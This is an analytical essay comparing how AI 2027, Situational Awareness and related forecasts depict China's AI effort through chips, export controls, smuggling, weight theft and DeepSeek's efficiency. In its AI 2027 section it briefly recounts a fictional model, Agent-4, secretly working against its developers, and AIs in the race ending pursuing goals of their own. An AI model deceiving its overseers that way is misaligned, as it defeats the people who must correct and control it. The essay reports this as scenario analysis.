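# How American Short-Timeline AI Scenarios Portray China

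## The scenarios and the part China plays in them

A short-timeline AI scenario is a story or forecast, with specific dates, in which AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work within a few years of the scenario's writing. AI at that level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AI far better than the best human at every such task is called superintelligence. American writers have produced several influential scenarios of this kind since 2024. The main characters are American companies and the American government. China is the rival, behind and short of advanced chips but close enough that fear of it drives decisions in Washington.

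The most detailed of these scenarios is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese competitor, DeepCent, almost month by month. Ten months earlier, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner had called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two scenarios for 2028. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen. In Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary, the US and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

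### Basic terms

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander describes the US and China as competing on three levels: compute, models, and applications. Export controls, in this debate, are the US rules that limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

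Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Know-how is harder to guard. The research organization RAND points out that a company can keep its weights in one place, but the insights behind them are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Writers on the subject often call the most valuable of these insights algorithmic secrets.

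An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which lets a developer acquire some of the existing model's abilities without having its weights.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 10, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would have made in ten months without AI help. This is why characters in these stories worry so much about small gaps. At a multiplier of 25, two months of progress equal about four years of ordinary algorithmic research, so a rival two months behind is far behind technically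 but could catch up if the leader paused briefly.

### Authors and readers

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him shortly before he published. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), cautioned that his 165-page essay relied on a lot of speculation, but recommended it as a synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other. Fortune (2025) wrote that he seemed to most people to have appeared overnight, and that he went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), an opinion piece, said the fund had reached $45 billion before what it called a spectacular implosion in July 2026, and described the essay as a road map for a new Cold War.

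Policy writers quickly took up the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on protecting an American superintelligence effort from China, calls it an influential manifesto. The report also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. An unredacted version of the report circulated inside the Trump White House in the spring of 2025, its authors told TIME's Billy Perrigo for *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

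Kokotajlo is also a former OpenAI researcher. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, this meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Larsen, who founded an AI policy group; Dean, who was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard; and Alexander, a well-known blogger who rewrote the material to make it readable.

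The five offered the result as their best guess and as one of many possible futures. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They invited readers to "debate and counter this scenario" and planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. They were less confident in the forecast after 2026. Through that year it extends existing trends, but later events depend on AI speeding up its own development, which they thought much harder to predict. Six weeks after publication, Kokotajlo was already leaning towards 2028 in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*.

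Rodriguez reports that more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks, including Vice President JD Vance. Vance later told Douthat in an interview that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

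The blogger SE Gyges focused on that answer in an exchange with a defender of the scenario, posted as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Gyges argued that readers take the story as a warning about competition with China far more than about unsafe AI. In Gyges's view, the plot encourages this reading because only American AI ever has a chance of being aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The defender answered that DeepCent's presence changes little, because what matters is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, whoever builds it. Another commenter noted that Washington had treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, and thought it a good sign that Vance had not dismissed a pause out of hand.

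The commenter is right that the rivalry is older than the scenario. But Gyges has a point about the plot, since the main reason the American characters give for not stopping is how close China is.

By the summer, members of Congress were also discussing competition with China alongside the risk of losing control of AI. On June 25, 2025, a House committee held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, reported that the session focused on beating China, but that lawmakers also asked about automated AI research and whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of a superintelligence. Lawmakers could have drawn these questions from many sources, so the hearing is better evidence of a shared outlook than of any one scenario's influence.

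### China's story in *AI 2027*

China plays little part at the start of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centers and training AI that is especially good at AI research, hoping to outpace its American competitors and the Chinese company DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing technology company, and protection against a foreign state is a distant goal.

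In AI 2027, China "wakes up" to the AI race in mid-2026. Export controls and a lack of government support have left it with about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it smuggled. DeepCent does impressive work with its share but is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The General Secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, which he distrusts. But hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalize Chinese AI research. Companies have to start sharing information immediately. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, and most of the country's new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members already talk about blockading or invading Taiwan, whose factories make most of America's AI chips.

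The merger does not make up for China's weaker models, which slow its research. So China's intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they can succeed perhaps once, because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security. They must decide whether to steal Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

China waits before stealing OpenBrain's model weights. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. In February, after the company shows the model to US officials, Chinese leaders order the theft, and their agents get the weights out. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries also reposition forces around Taiwan.

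China still trails OpenBrain after acquiring Agent-2. OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, within weeks, and by August 2027 China is two months behind and moving at roughly half of OpenBrain's pace. China's AI gives it a progress multiplier of 10, compared with America's 25, and AI 2027 attributes the difference mainly to compute. China's one advantage is that almost all of its chips are now devoted to a single project. It has lost its last spy inside OpenBrain. Chinese diplomats sound out the Americans about an arms control treaty without success, while hawks in Beijing press for action against Taiwan and the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers.

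In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it. The company's leaders are open to the idea, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause might give China the lead. In October a whistleblower tells the press, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors told the national-security outlet Lawfare that in the race ending people discover too late that the AIs have goals of their own, while in the slowdown ending the committee keeps control of the AIs and so holds enormous power.

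China affects the American side of the plot mainly through that two-month gap. If DeepCent were a year behind, OpenBrain could set Agent-4 aside for several months and still be first, but if the two companies were level, even a pause of a few weeks would look dangerous. The assumptions about chips, theft and nationalization therefore determine how cautious the American characters think they can be.

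### Building and stealing in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner gave China better odds. He rated the Chinese models of mid-2024 as equal at best to those of second-tier American laboratories, and said some were little more than copies of American open releases. But he thought the Chinese state had not yet tried. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that once it did, it had a clear path to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms."

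The part of the argument about building starts with chips. Chinese factories could already make chips at 7 nanometers, the generation Nvidia had used a few years earlier for the A100, a standard AI chip. The most advanced chips of the day were two generations ahead, at 3 nanometers. Aschenbrenner estimated from prices and performance that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave a third to a half as much computing per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia product. He thought China could absorb the extra cost, because manufacturing, including memory and packaging, makes up less than 20 percent of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is therefore at most 12 percent of the total, and tripling it would raise the total by at most about a quarter.

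Quantity is a harder problem for China than cost. Aschenbrenner conceded that outsiders disputed how many usable chips China's factories got from each batch, and he called the quantity they could produce a critical open question. *Why America Wins*, published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, gave a much less favorable answer. It argued that China would not make its own chips quickly enough to matter by 2027, because SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, had lower yields and worse performance, and only ASML of the Netherlands had managed to build the machines that the most advanced production requires. The disagreement is partly about time, since Aschenbrenner was asking what China could do "in a few years", and a shortage that decides a race ending in 2027 may matter less in a longer one.

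He also expected electricity, rather than chips, to limit the largest projects. A trillion-dollar training cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. American builders could spend a decade on permits and environmental review. In *AI 2027*, China gathers its chips beside a huge nuclear plant, but it has too few chips, and the power does not help DeepCent catch up.

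The other half of the plan was to steal American companies' secrets. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Lock Down the Labs* that export controls perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, while better algorithms could be as useful as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He thought American companies were hardly protecting these algorithms. Thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, and people talked about them at parties. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where only level 4 offered a chance against the most capable states. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless the companies improved their security.

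Aschenbrenner argued that a stolen recipe would be useful to China even without the experience of the people who wrote it. Running a very large training job takes practical skill, but he thought Chinese engineers had shown that they had it. They lacked only the recipe, which someone could explain in an hour's call. He feared the theft of weights even more. A country that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion could start its own, and if it took fewer precautions than the Americans, it might finish first. In *AI 2027*, China steals such a researcher but runs it on too few chips to catch up.

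Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on whether China would make the attempt at all. He allowed that the Chinese government might prove incompetent, or might regulate AI heavily out of fear for its own rule, but he would not count on either. He expected dramatic advances in AI to rouse Beijing much as he expected them to rouse Washington. That is a guess about how governments respond to a threat, and it is not based on anything Chinese leaders had said about AGI.

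The two works also differ on which country merges its companies. In *The Project*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that leading American laboratories would more or less voluntarily combine in a government effort by 2027 or 2028. He expected a "formidable AGI effort" from China by then but did not describe how it would be organized. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have China nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. In their scenario, the American president puts off the same step after being told that a takeover would ruin a successful industry.

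*Situational Awareness* is the bleaker of the two on war and diplomacy. Aschenbrenner thought an early safety treaty was fanciful because either side could break out of it and win within months. He proposed instead that the United States build a lead of perhaps two years, use part of it to work on safety, and offer China a deal once the outcome was clear. He also noted that forecasts of AGI and of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan both pointed to 2027. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the writer Philipp Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 2026 and found them more accurate on compute and energy than on politics.

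Six assumptions underlie the role that both works give China.

| Assumption | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A shortage of compute holds China back throughout; its own chips are about three years behind. | Chinese 7-nanometer chips are good enough, and China can build power plants and data centers faster. |
| Theft | Spies pass on secrets for years, and China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. | Without much better security, China gets the key algorithms within 12 to 24 months and could later take AGI itself. |
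| Aims | China's leader distrusts software companies until mid-2026, then commits fully to the race. | China is probably not yet committed in 2024 but will be once AI's power becomes obvious. |
| Centralization | Nationalization begins in mid-2026; by August 2027 almost all Chinese compute serves DeepCent. | American laboratories merge under the government by 2027 or 2028; the form of China's effort is left open. |
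| Crisis choices | Sabotage, threats around Taiwan and failed treaty overtures come before the two endings. | An early treaty would not hold; a deal becomes possible after a clear American lead; war is a real risk. |
| Dates | Superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 in the race ending; the authors' median forecasts were somewhat later. | AGI is plausible by 2027, with superintelligence by the end of the decade. |

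## How a shortage of chips becomes a lag of months

Many readers of *AI 2027* thought it underestimated China, which has talented researchers, strong companies and plenty of electricity. The AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that the contest depends mainly on compute. *Why America Wins* had to explain both why the United States stays ahead and why it leads by only three to six months when it has five times as many chips.

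### Five to one between countries, two to one between projects

The authors estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and they expected those shares to hold through 2027. The best chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on American and allied equipment, so the US government can influence who buys them. The authors thought export controls had made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending only a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At those rates, China would add roughly one unit of compute for every six that the United States added, close to the existing ratio of one to five.

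But no company trains a model with all of its country's chips, so the comparison that matters is between single projects. The authors estimate that Google, probably the company with the most compute, has about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In their scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world total, in one project. American chips stay divided among competitors, but the authors expected the leading company's share to grow to between 15 and 20 percent of the world total, which would give it 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

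To compare the leading American company's chips with those of China's national project, the national ratio of 5 is multiplied by the company's share of American chips and divided by the project's share of Chinese chips. A company with 15 percent of the world total has a fifth of America's 75 percent, so its advantage over the project is 5 × 0.20 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.5.

The same calculation can be done in chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. (An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) The United States would have 75 million of these and China 15 million, but the race would be between an American company with 15 to 20 million and a Chinese project with 10 million.

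Small changes in how much each side concentrates its chips make a large difference to the result. The table gives the leading American project's compute as a multiple of the Chinese project's.

| Chinese project's share of world compute | US leader has 10% | US leader has 15% | US leader has 20% | US project has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (DeepSeek alone) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| 5% (a third of China's chips) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
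| 10% (the scenario's merger) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 15% (every Chinese chip) | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

If China pooled all its chips and the leading American company had 15 percent, the two would have equal compute. If both countries pooled two-thirds of their chips, the fivefold American advantage would return. The authors think they are being generous to China by assuming that Washington enforces its controls poorly and that Beijing merges nearly all its compute by 2027 while American companies hardly merge at all. The most generous assumption is the Chinese merger, without which the leading American company would have 15 to 20 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

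The scenario gives no formula for turning a ratio of chips into months, but Dean's figures allow a rough estimate. He projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a project with two-thirds of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had four months earlier, and a project with half is about seven months behind. That is close to the scenario's three to six months. A fivefold gap would mean a lag of about 16 months. Anthropic argued in its 2028 scenarios that tighter chip controls, together with action against distillation, might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. By the same arithmetic, that lead corresponds to having about 3.4 to 12 times as much compute.

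This conversion considers only compute, and it fails badly for DeepSeek. With 1 percent of world compute against OpenAI's 5 to 10 percent, DeepSeek should have been 16 to 23 months behind in early 2025, but the scenario's guess was that the real gap was only a matter of months. The scenario attributes the difference to the spread of ideas, since researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and anyone can learn about a model by using it. The ratio of chips is therefore a better guide to how far behind China would be if ideas did not spread than to how far behind it is.

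### Where the scenario's Chinese chips come from

In *AI 2027*, China's stock of AI compute doubles from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026. Of the 1.5 million added, 800,000 come from 2 million Huawei 910C chips and 250,000 from about a million weaker foreign chips that China can import legally. The other 450,000, or 30 percent of the new compute, come from 60,000 smuggled GB300s, which make up about 2 percent of the new chips. The GB300 was among Nvidia's most powerful products.

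The scenario puts China's 3 million at 12 percent of the world total, while the later essay uses 15 percent. Dean estimated that China used 14 percent in 2024 and would use 12 or 13 percent by 2027. He counted the chips that Chinese companies use anywhere in the world, so his figures include half of the chips owned outside the United States and China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. For the share of world compute that China used to develop AGI in 2024, he gives 3 percent in one passage and 2 percent in another. For 2026, the AI Futures Project assumes 11 percent for China and 87 percent for the United States, according to the *Compute Forecast* that accompanies the scenario Europe 2031.

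The choice between 12 and 15 percent matters little, because the two versions also differ on how much of its compute China pools. Dean had China devoting 90 percent of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027. That would give the national project about 12 percent of the world total, while the leading American company would have 20 percent, or 1.7 times as much. In the essay, the ratio is 1.5 to 2.

AI 2027 acknowledges that chip counts also overstate China's position. DeepCent has to connect more chips, of lower average quality and from several makers, and many of them cannot run CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers rely on. Its training code is slower, more complicated and more likely to fail. In the story, DeepCent needs the stolen Agent-2 model to make good use of its chips, and uses it to fix most of these problems within a month or two.

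### Why more researchers would not make up the difference

Better algorithms can substitute for chips, and China might have more people to invent them. It has four times America's population and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project doubts that this gives China an advantage, because American companies recruit worldwide and good ideas soon spread between the two countries. It also thought that DeepSeek's efficiency, though remarkable, had not put China ahead.

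Their main reply is that researchers need chips too, because testing each idea for a better training method uses compute. They point out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, tried to measure how much this slows research. They imagined AI researchers as good as the best human ones, 30 times as fast as a company's staff and 30 times as numerous. They estimated that this roughly thousandfold increase in labor would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 25.

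Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the figure in steps. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 60 percent of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because researchers at leading companies depend more on compute, and then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the compute, which gave 22 percent. Thirty times 22 percent is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for bringing everyone up to the standard of the best researcher. They then cut the result by about half, to 26, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The 90 percent range was 8 to 139.

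Another method, based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24. But when Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the separate ways such AIs would help and multiplied the effects together, they got 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. If they had not adjusted the six-person poll's original 60 percent, the first step would have given about 14 instead of 7, and the final answer would have been around 50. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, and published a new model to replace it.

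Dean's projection of how the leading company divides its chips follows the same reasoning. Experiments take 4 percent of its compute in 2024 and 35 percent by late 2027. Running the AI researchers takes only about 6 percent, because more of them would not have enough chips for their experiments.

The AI Futures Project concludes that even if China had two to four times as much talent, this would matter little compared with a thousandfold increase. That is true, but America's lead in chips is also small on that scale. The forecast's own numbers allow a fairer comparison. If 30 times as many researchers triple the pace, then with the same diminishing returns, four times as many would raise it by more than half. Having half as many chips would lower it by about a quarter. A fourfold advantage in researchers would therefore more than make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, and a twofold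 advantage would nearly do so, but neither would provide the chips for a large training run.

The reply about talent works only once AI does most of the research. From then on, the size of a country's research workforce depends on its supply of chips, and the number of human experts hardly matters. Before then, talent could offset much of the chip shortage.

Some skeptics think compute restricts research even more tightly than the scenario assumes. As Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, they expect a decades-long cycle in which AI improves a little, helps build more chips, and then improves a little more. If they are right, chips matter more than the scenario assumes, but a lead of a few months matters much less.

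### Electricity and homemade chips

Other readers objected that China can build power plants far more quickly than the United States, which was also Aschenbrenner's point. The AI Futures Project answered that a country needs extra electricity only for the chips it has. Dean projected that by the end of 2027 AI would use about 50 gigawatts in the United States, around 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity, and that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts worldwide. The project thought American companies could get that much power in time, though it accepted that a later intelligence explosion would be better for China.

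The objection about chipmaking is harder to answer because China is putting so much effort into making chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* urged readers to take such predictions seriously. Huawei also sells CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its chips closely enough to make up for some of their individual weakness.

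The AI Futures Project replied that Huawei's best chips still depended on silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Even with those parts, Huawei's CloudMatrix system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as an Nvidia system of equal performance. The Project expected the cost to rise further if Huawei had to switch to Chinese suppliers.

Later evidence supports the scenario's estimates. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia would make 5.9 million, each far more powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The scenario projected 800,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in the year to mid-2026. It overestimated the number of chips but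 rated each one lower than Epoch AI does, so its total was about right.

Epoch AI finds that the tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to use up that stock in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity, about a third use foreign high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining sixth or so use the Chinese version. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times the domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

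SMIC makes a growing share of the processors. Its best production line fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei made the processors in its 2026 models smaller than before, probably because large ones are more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, and *AI 2027* puts Chinese chips about three years behind. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire also argued that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia.

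Software widens the gap in practice. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. Large clusters of Huawei chips also have not matched the capacity of the biggest American sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

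### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5 percent to about 14 percent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and production data to trace where chips had ended up since 2022 and found that about 10 percent of the compute was in China and 72 percent in the United States.

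*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds up every source of compute that its analyst could identify. He estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague independently arrived at the same figure by estimating how much compute China's AI industry needs, though he warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

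| Source of Chinese compute, by ChinaTalk's count | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

About 1.8 million chips are inside China, or 9 percent of a world total of roughly 20 million. Including rented chips raises the share to 14 percent. Most of these figures cover chips acquired by the end of 2025, halfway between the dates for which *AI 2027* gives China 1.5 million and 3 million chips. *AI 2027* was therefore only slightly too high. Dean's projection of 18 million chips worldwide by the end of 2025 was also close.

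American compute has become more concentrated, as the authors expected. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, more than twice ChinaTalk's count for all of China. OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, went from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and used about half of them to serve customers.

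By these figures, if China had pooled two-thirds of the chips on its territory at the end of 2025, the project would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI would have had 1.4 times as many. That ratio is just below the range in *Why America Wins*. The modest gap between projects is therefore realistic if China merges its compute. Otherwise the comparison is between individual companies, and the gap is much larger.

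### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers have brought about as much compute into China as the scenario assumes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025. The estimate combines indictments and press investigations that show chips leaving legal supply chains with reports from inside China about how many sellers there are and how much they sell. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

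Two cases account for most of the known total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations, but trade records also suggest diversion to China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

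ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more computing power by renting chips than through smuggling, and US rules generally allowed renting until November 2026. Rented computing power is also the hardest to measure, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and much of the uncertainty comes from a single ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk's analyst doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips because of the delay in sending data to and from them. A reader replied that distance should not prevent training and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about distance, since during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center.

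Rented chips have serious drawbacks for a project like the one in *AI 2027*. Beijing cannot move them to a guarded site beside a nuclear plant, and Washington can try to cut off access to them.

### Changing export rules

The AI Futures Project assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its export controls poorly. It noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of them, had a budget of about $200 million, and argued that a few hundred million more could decide the race. Since then, US policy has tightened in some ways and loosened in others.

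In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring export licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. It relented in July, but then China restricted H20 imports. In December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming they should refuse.

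Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that H200 shipments had stalled by spring and that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. Most of the legal imports counted in the scenario had not arrived, partly because of American controls and partly because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In the scenario, China has no such preference and takes every chip it can get.

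Washington then turned to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on whether Chinese firms had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licenses. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that companies based in China need a license for such chips wherever they operate. Data centers that already had them could keep using them until further notice, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

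The most important change came in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced a rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

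Strict enforcement of the rule could threaten more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count. Suppose a Chinese developer lost its rented chips and needed six more months to release each new model. A company's lag is longest just before a release, so the delay could add as much as six months at that point.

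## What DeepSeek's 2025 models showed, and the gap since then

Two releases around the start of 2025 made DeepSeek look closer to OpenAI than its chip supply would predict. It had about 1 percent of the world's compute and, based on compute alone, should have trailed OpenAI by well over a year. On December 26, 2024, it published V3, a general-purpose model that it rated about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that the training run had cost $5.6 million. On January 20, 2025, it published R1, which reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first models of that kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, four months earlier.

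According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before then, and the news wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. If a couple of thousand second-best chips were enough to match the leading American companies, American control over the chip supply would make little difference.

### How DeepSeek saved compute on V3

The largest saving came from using only part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Much of the network consists of small subnetworks called experts, and a trained router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

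Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, and DeepSeek did not invent it. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers normally add a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mostly on a bias, a number added to each expert's score when the router made its choice. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its engineers adjusted the bias slightly after each training step, lowering it if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was underused.

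The number of active parameters gives a quick estimate of training compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, and that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek had therefore trained a better model with about a sixth of the compute, 21 months later. This means the compute needed for a given ability halved about every eight months, which is fast but steady progress rather than a sudden leap.

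DeepSeek's numbers, which some people doubted, are at least consistent with one another. For the main part of training to take the reported 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip must have performed about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is a little over a third of the chip's rated speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run. Anyone can also check the parameter count, because the weights are public.

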